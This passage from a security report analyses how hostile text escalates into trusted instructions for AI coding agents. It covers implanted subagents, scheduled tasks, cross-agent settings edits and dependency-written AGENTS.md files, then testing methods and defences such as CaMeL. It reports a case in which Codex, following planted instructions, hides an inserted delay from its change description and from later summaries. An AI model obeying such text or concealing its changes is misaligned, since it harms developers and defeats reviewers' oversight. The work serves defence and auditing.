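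Plugins (installable packages of extensions) can also change after a user reviews them. Claude Code and Codex update them in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). A developer can pin a plugin to a reviewed version, but researchers at AIR found in May 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI never verified that they had fetched the pinned version. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 18, Microsoft had not patched Copilot, and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching it.

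### From tool output to a system prompt

The largest possible rise in authority is from tool output to a system prompt. In a two-stage test, He and colleagues tried this on the six harnesses from their delegation experiment. In the first stage, hostile repository text led the agent to delegate a setup step. That step installed a custom subagent and an instruction file that routed ordinary tasks to the subagent. In the second stage, the user asked the agent to start the to-do application. The job went to the implanted subagent, whose system prompt contained an instruction to add harmful behaviour to the application's code.

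That system prompt had two versions. The open version stated the harmful behaviour in full, while the concealed version only referred to a separate script that contained it.

| Harness | Installation succeeded | Objectives reached, open version | Objectives reached, concealed version | Success per attempt, concealed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46.2% | 0/13 | 13/13 | 86.7% |
| Codex | 100% | 7/13 | 13/13 | 100% |
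| Gemini CLI | 100% | 8/13 | 13/13 | 86.7% |
| Qwen Code | 76.9% | 11/13 | 13/13 | 65.0% |
| Kimi | 84.6% | 7/13 | 13/13 | 86.7% |
| OpenCode | 100% | 13/13 | 13/13 | 86.7% |

The installation rates for Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code come from runs with a permission reviewer switched on, and all the other figures in the table come from runs without one. With the reviewer on, the open version reached one objective in Codex, eight in Qwen Code and none in Claude Code, which brings its total to 55 of 117. The concealed version reached every objective in these configurations too.

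Claude Code refused the open version, but its zero is less reassuring than it looks. It declined because it considered the change unrelated to starting the server, and it did not explicitly call the instruction malicious. It might have made a harmful change that seemed to belong to the task. In the concealed version, the models tended to follow the steps in the system prompt, which did not include reading the script.

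He and colleagues conclude that placing an instruction at the system level substantially weakens a model's resistance. Most of the comparisons with their baseline support this. The number of objectives the attacks achieved rose from zero to seven on both Codex and Kimi, and from one to 13 on OpenCode. But on Gemini CLI it rose only from seven to eight, and the attacks failed at two objectives that the baseline attacks had achieved. The tasks also differed, since the baseline asked an agent to run harmful code and the implanted subagent had to write it into an application. As with delegation, only a controlled comparison could isolate the effect of the instruction's level.

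The per-attempt success rates appear to cover only the second stage, so the whole attack is less likely to succeed wherever installation can fail. But installation has to succeed only once. After that, the subagent is available in every later session until someone removes it.

Removing an implanted subagent may take longer than expected if it has the same name as a built-in one. In Codex, a custom subagent overrides a built-in one with the same name, so a session record that shows only the name doesn't show which definition the subagent received.

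### Goals, scheduled tasks and skills

If an agent stops a long task too early, the harness usually resends the stored goal to keep it working. For a scheduled task, the harness sends the stored text at a set time. Both usually arrive as user messages, so text from a file can gain authority even when no subagent is involved.

He and colleagues tested four of these paths: stored goals in Codex, and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. All four reached all 13 objectives. They report only which objectives succeeded for these paths, not how many attempts each took, so the result shows that the paths work but not how reliably.

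A scheduled task is harder to trace than a brief because its text may come from a file that entered the system days earlier. When the task starts, the agent sees the request but not the hostile document it came from.

Some designs avoid part of the problem. Qwen Code only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent has to fetch the goal's text with a tool. This should keep the text at the tool level, since it isn't sent back as a user message. Qwen Code also lets only the user create a goal, as do the goal plugin for Gemini CLI and the scheduling plugin for OpenCode that the researchers examined. In Kimi, the agent can create both goals and scheduled tasks.

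Skills can raise the privilege level of text. According to He and colleagues, a skill's body arrives at the user level when an agent invokes the skill, and its name and description can load at the system level. The experiments did not include skills, so the evidence for escalation through skills is weaker than for goals and scheduled tasks.

A skill can also change hands after installation. Help Net Security reports that AIR says it found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. A review at installation would not catch instructions that a new owner added later.

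### When one agent writes another's settings

Many developers use two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one check the other's work. Each agent may protect its own settings but treat the other agent's settings as ordinary project files.

In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that one coding agent can change the settings another agent later loads. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a prompt injection takes control of GitHub Copilot and makes it change Claude Code's tool-server settings. Copilot can also change Claude Code's instruction file. When the developer next uses Claude Code, the harness loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

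Vendors had by then begun preventing agents from overwriting their own settings without permission, but Copilot could still create and edit other agents' files. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might look at improvements.

*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) found the same weakness between Claude Code and Codex. Both agents generally refused to weaken their own settings when asked directly, and the Codex sandbox made Codex's own configuration folder read-only. But each agent was willing to weaken the other's settings. Codex could do this without escaping its sandbox because Claude Code's settings were in the part of the project that Codex had permission to edit.

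Kaplan compares this to a PowerShell profile, a script that runs whenever the Windows command shell starts. A program with few rights can edit the profile, and the edited script then runs with administrator rights when an administrator opens the shell. Similarly, a change made by a sandboxed agent can take effect when the user next launches an agent with no sandbox or with looser approval rules.

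The two demonstrations show that the path exists, but they don't include success rates, and the behaviour changes quickly. Only two minor versions earlier, Codex would rewrite its own settings. Both products let an administrator set central rules that project files cannot override, but someone has to configure these rules separately for every agent that works on the project.

### An instruction file written by a dependency

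A software library, as well as an agent, can write the instructions that later sessions obey. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described a test of this. NVIDIA's security team built a malicious library and a simple program that used it, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting.

When Codex built the program, the library ran and created an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions. It inserted a five-minute delay into the program and left the delay out of its description of the change. It also added a comment to the project's code, meant to keep any model that later summarised the change from mentioning the delay.

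The library created the file only when it detected Codex, so a developer who tried it outside Codex would have seen nothing wrong.

In this case the boundary between installed code and trusted instructions failed. NVIDIA had switched off the agent's internet access, but this made no difference because the hostile library was already part of the build. The test is a less clear example of instruction privilege escalation. Codex normally loads AGENTS.md at the user level, but here the file appeared during the task, so the agent may have found it and read it as tool output.

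OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not add significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA accepts that the attacker must already be able to run code, but considers control over the agent a new kind of supply-chain risk.

### Instructions passed between workflow stages

Automated workflows have a similar problem when one agent leaves files for the next. Elad Meged of Novee Security presented a case at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. OpenAI was using Codex to find duplicate issues in one of its own repositories, and the workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes how an attacker could get the first run to write instructions to AGENTS.md. The second run had more privileges and loaded the file as trusted.

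Anyone who could open an issue could start this attack. The boundary between the two runs failed because they shared a folder that the first run could write to. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*.

This protects OpenAI's repository but not other people's workflows. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found more than 100 public repositories, across the three vendors, with configurations similar to those it had attacked. The count doesn't show how many of them an outsider could exploit.

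Automation also removes the person who might notice something odd. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) found that Codex in non-interactive mode carried out hostile instructions from AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request.

Novee's findings on Anthropic's and Google's workflows also involved a decision that a later stage trusted too much, although they did not depend on an instruction file. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged describes a harness approving a command because it only reads data, which stops being harmless if the next stage publishes the output. Anthropic issued several patches. Google rated its flaw at the maximum severity of 10.0 and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present.

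### When the attacker can already run code

In its reply to NVIDIA, OpenAI reasonably objects that if an attacker's code already runs with a developer's full access, it can steal the developer's keys or change the source files itself, so getting an agent to do the same thing adds nothing.

The objection mostly holds for NVIDIA's test, because the library could have caused the delay on its own whenever the program called it. The agent did put the delay into the project's source, where it would remain after someone removed the library, and kept it out of the description that a human reviewer would read. Both help an attacker, but only modestly compared with running code inside the build.

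In the other cases, the attacker initially cannot run code or can run it only under restrictions. What the attacker gains depends on who reads the file later.

| Case | What the attacker controls at first | What the later reader adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot and Claude Code | Text that Copilot reads | Code that runs when the developer uses Claude Code |
| Claude Code and Codex | Text that either agent reads | Another agent, with weaker controls than before |
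| OpenAI's issue workflow | The text of a public issue | A second run with more privileges |

Programs other than agents can also be the more privileged reader. Pillar Security found that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could stay inside their sandboxes and write a file that a trusted program outside would later run, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. This would help even an attacker who could already run code inside the sandbox, because the sandbox's limits don't apply to the program outside.

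OpenAI's two responses fit this distinction. It saw little added risk when a dependency could already run code in the agent's environment, but redesigned its own workflow when an outsider's text could reach a more privileged run.

Instructions that persist into later sessions can give an attacker more power even when those sessions have the same permissions as the first. In the two-stage attack by He and colleagues, the attacker's installation script had already run on the user's machine, so it could have done some of the damage immediately. The implanted subagent gave the attacker access to later sessions, which might involve new files or credentials. If a project shares its instruction file through version control, the hostile text can also reach teammates who never ran the original code.

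Persistence gives the attacker little extra if the environment disappears after each task and nobody commits the changed file. The auditor should judge each case by comparing what the attacker's text or code could do when it wrote the file with what every later reader of the file can do, and for how long.

### Auditing standing configuration

An auditor needs one project-wide inventory of the files and settings that later sessions obey, covering every agent and automated workflow, because separate inventories for each agent would miss cases where one agent changes a file or setting that another obeys. The auditor should run the checks in a disposable copy of the project with no real credentials.

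1. **List everything that loads.** Start with the text sources already on the map, then add the hooks, tool servers and approval settings that never reach a model. Include settings in the user's home folder and anything that plugins install. Record stored goals and scheduled tasks as well, and look for the user message that asked for each one.

2. **Find out who can write each item.** Consider outside contributors and plugin publishers as well as the project's own developers. Then test what each agent, subagent, build script and earlier workflow stage can change. The test should include creating a file that doesn't exist yet, because a rule that protects existing files may not prevent this.

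3. **Find out when a change takes effect.** Put a different canary in each text file and check for it later in the same session, after a restart and in a new session. For a skill or custom subagent, invoke it as well. Hooks and settings need a harmless change that the auditor can observe without asking the model. For plugins, compare the installed files with the reviewed version after an automatic update, since the pinned version number alone may be misleading.

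4. **Check whether the user has to consent.** Consent to writing a file and consent to loading it are separate, so test both. The user should be able to see the changed text before approving it. Confirm that no project setting takes effect before the trust prompt appears, and change a file after the user has approved the folder to see whether the harness asks again. Repeat this in non-interactive mode, where nobody can answer a prompt.

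5. **Compare the writer with every reader.** List the tools, credentials, network access and approval rules on both sides. Mark an item as a possible escalation if a reader has any power that the writer lacks, or if the text remains in force after the writer has lost access.

For AGENTS.md in the library example, the record might show that the orchestrator can edit the file without asking, and that the harness loads the new version at the system level at the next launch without showing the user what changed. If a nightly release job with publishing credentials also loads the file, a changelog line that the orchestrator saved there could influence an agent with far more power than the orchestrator has.

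## Building a test and reading its results

The audits described so far find the paths along which a stranger's text can gain authority. An auditor also needs a test whose results can be compared across runs, to measure how often agents act on that text and whether a fix has helped. The test should run in an isolated copy of the system with the same harness version, models, prompts, plugins and permissions as the real one, but with fake credentials and no connection to real accounts or shared folders. The auditor restores the copy from a snapshot before each run, because a canary left in AGENTS.md or a memory store would contaminate the next run.

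The canary needs an effect that the auditor can check, such as the marker file in the changelog example. The file should have a different random name for every source in every run, so that the name identifies one document in one run.

A harmless canary is an imperfect test because an agent may follow an untrusted instruction to create an empty file but refuse one to delete a database. The auditor can reduce this problem by having the user forbid the action in advance, for example by declaring the file's destination folder off limits. Creating the file is then still harmless but clearly unauthorised.

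### Four arms for each path

A count of marker files means little without a comparison, so each path needs four versions of the same task, or arms, much like those Wang and Mannby used for their forged records.

| Arm | What happens in the run | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The usual delegation, with no canary in the files | Shows what goes wrong without any hostile text |
| Direct | One agent reads the canary and does the task itself | Gives the rate for ordinary prompt injection |
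| Relayed | The canary passes through another agent, in a brief or a report | Gives the rate for the path under test |
| Same-strength relay | The same route, but the subagent runs on the orchestrator's model | Separates the effect of the handoff from that of a weaker model |

If the relayed arm fails much more often than the direct arm but the same-strength relay does not, the weaker model is the likely cause. If both relays fail more often, the auditor should examine the handoff, including the message label, the missing context and the wording of the brief.

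Differences in prompt wording are easy to overlook. In Wang and Mannby's tests, the direct reader had to choose between two named answers, whereas the orchestrator wrote its own brief and asked the subagent to summarise the files. They designed a further control, the matched brief, which gives the subagent the direct reader's prompt word for word. They could run it only in a small harness of their own, because neither Claude Code nor Codex let them rewrite the brief. An auditor who can't rewrite the brief can at least save every brief and check how far it differs from the direct prompt.

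The auditor also has to confirm that the handoff took place. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large document reviews and left them free to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Fable in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and the Codex and Gemini CLI agents never did. With prompts like these, a relayed arm could show no escalation because nothing was relayed, and a direct arm could contain unrequested subagents. It is best to switch off delegation in the direct arm and, where the harness allows it, to remove the orchestrator's file tools in the relayed arms. Separate runs with natural prompts can then measure how often the system delegates on its own.

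Each case should run several times in every arm, in random order. Results for the same case can vary between runs, so a single run in each arm can easily show a difference that is due to chance. Random order also prevents a change on the model provider's side from affecting only one arm.

### Logging how far the canary got

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a random token in each hostile text and logged how far it travelled through a chain of two agents. The first agent read a web page and saved a summary, and the second read the summary and sent a report. Without a defence, the token reached the final action in 8 of 8 runs with GPT-4o-mini, 8 of 8 with DeepSeek Chat, 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini, and none of 40 with two Claude models. In the Claude runs, the log recorded the token in the page that the first agent read, but never in the summary it saved.

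A count of final actions would not have shown this, because it would also have been zero if the summary had contained the token and the second agent had refused to act on it. The difference matters because, if the summarising model provides all the protection, replacing it with a cheaper one could remove that protection even if the acting agent stays the same.

For instruction privilege escalation, the log needs five events.

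| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Read | The canary is in a captured request to a model |
| Carried on | The canary's instruction is in a brief, report, summary or file that an agent wrote |
| Raised in level | A later request presents the instruction at a higher level than the one at which it entered |
| Acted on | An agent issued the tool call that the instruction asks for |
| Blocked | A permission rule, sandbox, permission reviewer or user stopped that call |

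The auditor should record "acted on" and "blocked" separately. If an agent tries to create the marker file and the sandbox stops it, the sandbox worked but the model failed, and a later change to the sandbox would expose that failure.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) captured requests from eight coding agents by placing a proxy between each agent and its model to record the prompts. Where they could not change the model's address, they captured the network traffic instead. They also watched the agents' configuration files and databases for changes. This monitoring would catch a canary that an agent saves for later.

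A search for the token can miss a rephrased instruction or match a warning that quotes the token, so the auditor should read a sample of the briefs and summaries, including some with no matches.

### Scoring by the state of the system

The final score should come from the files, the settings and the record of tool calls, because an agent's own account can be sincere but wrong. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) gives an example from a simulated shop, where an agent had to reconcile refunds. In the clean run, the agent issued two refunds and noted that another order had already been refunded. When its material included a planted claim, the agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepted the claim and issued a third refund of $3,612.59. Its report listed this refund as remediation. The work would have looked careful to anyone scoring the report, but a comparison with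 the clean run exposes the extra payment.

Success at the user's task doesn't rule out an attack. In Wang's tests, a compromised agent could send the correct report to the supervisor and then send a second one to the attacker. So the auditor should score the user's task and the canary's action separately in every run.

Automatic scoring can introduce errors. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, found that strict matching of tool arguments counted fewer correct actions than human reviewers judging blind. A script that looks for one exact command could likewise miss an agent that creates the marker file another way, so the script should check for the file itself. A person who doesn't know which arm a run came from should review the unclear cases.

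### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose 180 runs produce no marker file. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^180. That chance is 16% at a true rate of 1%, and still 2.6% at 2%.

The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which a clean result becomes too unlikely to accept, conventionally a chance of 2.5%. For zero failures in n runs, it is

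upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest true rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 40 | 8.8% |
| 180 | 2.0% |
| 780 | 0.47% |

The last two rows match the limits that Wang and Mannby report for their own zeros. It takes about 370 clean runs to bring the limit below 1% and about 3,700 to bring it below 0.1%.

Perfect scores for the attacker call for the same caution. Eight successes in eight runs, as with two of the models in Wang's relay test, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

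These limits cover only chance variation among runs of the same kind. If all 180 runs used one canary in one changelog, the 2% limit applies only to that combination, and a differently worded canary might succeed half the time.

### Rates over repeated attempts

Claude Code's rate of 31.7% in the delegation experiment came from 13 successes in 41 attempts. An attacker who plants text in a popular package doesn't have to succeed the first time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For five attempts at 31.7%, this gives

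1 − 0.683^5 ≈ 0.85

so a rate of less than a third becomes a chance of about 85%. Small rates also grow. The 2% that 180 clean runs leave open would reach 64% over 50 attempts.

The 85% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the attack always succeeded on 31.7% of tasks and never on the rest, repeating it on the same task would gain the attacker nothing. If the attacker learns from each failed attempt, the true figure could be higher than 85%. The sample is also small. Treating the 41 attempts as a fixed number gives a rough 95% interval of 20% to 47% for a single attempt, or 66% to 96% over five.

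The 31.7% is also slightly too high because each series of attempts stopped at its first success. For example, a tester might run an attack that works half the time, stop at the first success, and estimate the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts. Half of these tests would end after one attempt and give an estimate of 100%. Averaged over many tests, the estimate would be 69%, although the true rate is 50%.

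If all 13 objectives share one success rate, subtracting one success and one attempt from the totals removes the bias, and the estimate becomes 12/40, or 30%. Strictly, this correction requires testing until every objective succeeds. He and colleagues capped the number of attempts, but the cap made little difference here because no Claude Code series run without a reviewer needed more than five. For a new test, the simplest solution is to choose the number of attempts in advance and complete them all, regardless of the results.

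### Objectives achieved and success per attempt

Every harness in this experiment scored 13/13, which means that an attacker with up to ten attempts per goal reached each goal at least once. The score doesn't show how often individual attempts succeeded, so it hides the gap between Codex, where every attempt succeeded, and Claude Code, where some failed. Even if each attempt had only a 30% chance of success, a study of this design would report 13/13 about 69% of the time.

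A security team can decide whether to close an attack path by counting the objectives that attacks achieved at least once, because one success may be enough to cause serious damage. The team needs the success rate per attempt to estimate how many incidents to expect or to see whether a new version is better. For example, the attack success rate against a harness could fall from 100% to 30% while attacks still achieved 13 of 13 objectives at least once.

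Studies that collect successful attacks need the same care. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, 505 of 837 candidate attacks on Claude Code worked at least once within the attempt limit, as did 765 of 1,016 on Codex. The researchers kept only the successful attacks for their test set, which they say shows that such attacks are feasible, not how frequent they are.

### What existing benchmarks cover

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, remains the usual starting point. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments, and plants hostile text in what the tools return. It scores both the user's task and the attacker's by checking the tool calls and the resulting state of the environment. *SecOPD* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, still reports results on AgentDojo version 1.2.1, using 949 pairs of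 user and attacker tasks and one fixed attack. A good score is useful evidence of how a single agent responds to tool output, but weak evidence of how a multi-agent system handles briefs, reports or compaction.

Even for a single agent, where hostile text enters can change how often an attack succeeds. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models in AgentDojo and moved identical hostile text from a tool's output to its description. This reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. Gemini-3-Flash's average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Most models changed less, and testing only tool output understated the higher of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But an auditor can't know in advance how much the location matters for the model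 in use, so both places need a canary.

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested five multi-agent designs on four sets of harmful tasks. Its measure, DHARMA, records whether the orchestrator or a subagent stopped a task, whether other agents ignored a warning, or whether no agent objected. On a set of browser tasks, no agent objected in 66.4% of runs with Magentic and 30.4% with LangGraph. Magentic's orchestrator hands out single steps, such as a click, while LangGraph's subagents receive larger tasks. The paper attributes part of the problem to subagents that see too little of the task to recognise its purpose.

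Magentic, which splits the work among several agents, completed more of the harmful coding tasks than a single agent did (83.7% against 62.5%) but fewer of the browser tasks (33.6% against 46%). Most of these results come from GPT-4o, and another model classified the runs. The harmful request generally starts in the prompt, so the benchmark tests whether a team of agents recognises it as harmful, not whether the agents come to treat untrusted text as a trusted instruction.

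Benchmarks from 2026 examine handoffs more closely, but they mainly measure quality. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) scores whether a model that inherits unfinished work respects earlier decisions and completes what remains. *DecisionBench* (2026) measures the quality, cost, speed and frequency of delegation, but lists no security metric. DelegationBench concerns what a user has delegated to an agent, not delegation between agents. *Kill-Chain Canaries* is closer to what an auditor needs because it follows hostile text from one agent to another, but its agents share a memory store and its log doesn't record the instruction level. The auditor therefore still has to capture the requests and compare the levels.

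### Testing that adapts to the defence

A fixed set of canaries also becomes less informative once a defence exists, because the defence may recognise only their wording. In adaptive testing, the tester sees which attempts fail, changes the canary and tries again, as a real attacker would.

Two lines of research have replaced fixed tests in this way since late 2025. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and a large computing budget. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), this pushed the attack success rate against many published defences back above 90%. Ma and colleagues consider this result a valuable worst case, but hard to reproduce because people often helped write the attacks.

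Their own benchmark assumes a much weaker attacker, who can only observe whether a planted text worked. A model reviews the results so far, suggests why some texts did better and writes a new one, and the agent's behaviour supplies the next score. For a text x and a set of user requests C, the score is

S(x) = the number of requests in C on which the agent carries out the attacker's goal

Scoring each text over several requests favours one that works reliably over one that succeeded once by chance. It also matches the attacker's situation, since someone who edits a web page doesn't know what the next user will ask.

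Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models. PIGuard, a program that screens text for injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, and adapting the attacks raised that rate for four of them. The exception was Progent, which sets an agent's permissions and doesn't need to recognise hostile text. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so the rates may not carry over to current agents. The result shows, however, that a zero success rate on a fixed test can depend on how the attacks are worded.

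Attacks succeeded far more often when the user specified no action and left the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contained. So a coding test should include both precise requests ("change the version to 4.2") and open ones ("follow the setup guide").

Before adapting an attack, the auditor should check that the defence covers the path being tested. In Wang's tests, four defence settings failed against unadapted attacks in every run on two paths with two of the models. Wang attributes this to the defences having been built for other channels. That explanation fits a detector that scanned only outgoing queries, since the hostile text came in through tool results. It fits less well for markers that, by Wang's own description, surrounded tool results.

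An auditor can run a limited adaptive test with the same harmless goal throughout:

1. Divide the test tasks into a tuning set and a final set.
2. Run the fixed canaries on the tuning set, with the defence switched on.
3. Let a person or a model revise the wording after each round, up to a limit chosen in advance.
4. Freeze the best version, then run it a fixed number of times on the final set, in all the arms.

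The final set guards against choosing a wording that did well in tuning by chance. If 20 wordings each have a true success rate of 10% and get ten tuning runs, there is about a three in four chance that at least one will succeed in three or more. The clean arm is just as important, since a defence could stop every canary by blocking every update. Most of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested either remained insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

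### When to run the test again

A test result applies only to the combination of models, harness, prompts and plugins that was tested. Any of these can change without the user choosing it, for example through a background update.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The model behind any agent, summariser or permission reviewer | All four arms on every path where that model reads, writes or reviews text |
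| The harness version | The check of instruction levels on every path, then the arms, starting with any path where a level changed |
| A system prompt, compaction prompt or instruction file | Every path that leads into or through it |
| A plugin, skill or tool server, including a reworded tool description | Canaries in its output and in its description |
| Permissions, sandbox or approval settings | The runs in which an agent acted on the canary, to see what now blocks it |
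| A new or altered defence | The adaptive test and the clean arm |

A small part of the test should also run on a schedule, because a hosted model can change under the same name.

The test report should let another person repeat the work and recalculate every rate. It needs to state:

- the date, the exact versions and settings, and the model each agent really used;
- the paths tested, and the known paths left out;
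- the number of runs in each arm, the rule for stopping, and any runs excluded, with the reason;
- how many runs included the handoff, and the count for each of the five logged events;
- how the auditor scored the user's task and the canary's action, and how many runs a person checked;
- how many canary wordings the auditor tried, and whether they adapted to the defence;
- the raw counts behind each percentage, with a confidence interval.

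Raw counts also help readers catch mistakes. For one Codex configuration in the experiment with implanted subagents, He and colleagues report a success rate of 70.0% in their text and 72.2% in a table. The table also lists 13 successes in 18 attempts, which confirms the 72.2%.

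## Limiting what untrusted text can cause

A defence that does well in tests may still fail against a new attack. Some defences therefore assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead a model, and they limit what can happen as a result. Unlike classifiers, these defences don't need to detect hostile text.

### How trust labels spread

Most of these defences depend on a trust label for each piece of text. The harness stores the label outside the text, where no model can change it. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest label among them:

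trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

A summary that combines the user's request with a web page is untrusted, even if it looks harmless. Only the user, by approving the text, or a fixed rule in ordinary code may raise its trust label. A model may not, because a deceived model would raise the wrong labels.

Suppose the changelog in the library example lists version 4.2 as the latest and also contains the canary line, an instruction to create a marker file. The orchestrator reads the changelog and writes a brief for a subagent.

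| Step | Inputs | Correct label | What happens with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | User's request, changelog | Untrusted | The brief arrives as a user message, and the label is lost |
| Report | Brief, project files | Untrusted | The report arrives as tool output, with no mention of the changelog |
| Changing the version to 4.2 | Brief | Untrusted until a rule accepts the number | The subagent makes the change |
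| Creating the marker file | Brief | Untrusted, so the harness blocks it | The subagent creates the file if it obeys the line |

The brief is a plain string, so it cannot carry the label. If the system keeps the labels, the update can still go ahead. For example, a fixed rule might accept any value that has the form of a version number and appears in the official package registry, but no rule would accept a request for a marker file.

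A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so after it reads one untrusted changelog, everything it writes must also be labeled untrusted. A strict harness would then block all its later actions. The designs below differ mainly in how they avoid this.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that follow it, each at some cost in flexibility:

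- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan then execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Hostile text can still change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers.
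- **Dual LLM:** a planning model has tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The planner handles the answers as named variables without seeing their contents.
- **Code then execute:** the planner writes a complete program that calls the tools and the quarantined model.
- **Context minimisation:** the system removes text it no longer needs, including the user's prompt, which may contain something pasted from a hostile page.

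CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a working system of the code-then-execute kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes its operation in steps that come down to these:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
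3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

In the library example, the canary line would reach only the quarantined model. That model has no tools, and the program has no step that creates a marker file. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

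### When the plan is right and the value is wrong

Untrusted text can still supply a false value to a fixed plan. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to let his daughter in, using the ID from a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and grant access. But an attacker had added a line to the message that gave the attacker's ID as the guest's ID, so the agent let the attacker in.

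Typed return values have the same weakness. A quarantined model that may return only a version number can't return an instruction, but it can return the number of a version with a known security flaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues respond that the attacker often gains little from this. For instance, an attacker could use an injection to get a file classified as an invoice, but could get the same result by submitting a fake invoice. This argument holds when a wrong answer affects only the attacker's own document, but not when the answer decides who gets access or which package the agent installs.

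The best protection is to check the value against a source the attacker can't write to, such as the package registry or the owner's list of contacts. Requiring the reader to quote its source can expose a misreading, but not a false statement in the source. If the untrusted document is the only source, someone has to confirm the value, since a label can't establish whether it's true.

### Why securing each agent is not enough

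CaMeL was designed for one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and attacked it through a database. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, the orchestrator had the result summarised, and a third agent sent the message.

The hostile text did not change the first two agents' plans, because their planners never saw it. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the third agent's brief. That agent's planner treated the brief as its user's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The label was lost as in the changelog example, even though each agent kept its own labels correctly.

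They also prove that the problem is general, provided users can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result on. If an agent that reads untrusted data has a subagent, some request will make the agent put that data in the subagent's brief. If the agent has a parent, some request will make the parent call the agent, then call it again with the first answer in the new brief. In either case, untrusted data can change what an agent plans to do.

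Multi-CaMeL splits the subagent's brief into a message, which holds the instructions, and a separate set of variables, which holds anything that came from a tool. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on tool output. The subagent's planner reads only the message, and the planner's program fetches the variables, with their tags intact, while it runs.

| Measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
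|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Change in task success, average of five models | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in task success, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | – | −13.4 points | about −14 points |

The attack figures come from a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model. The task figures come from AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

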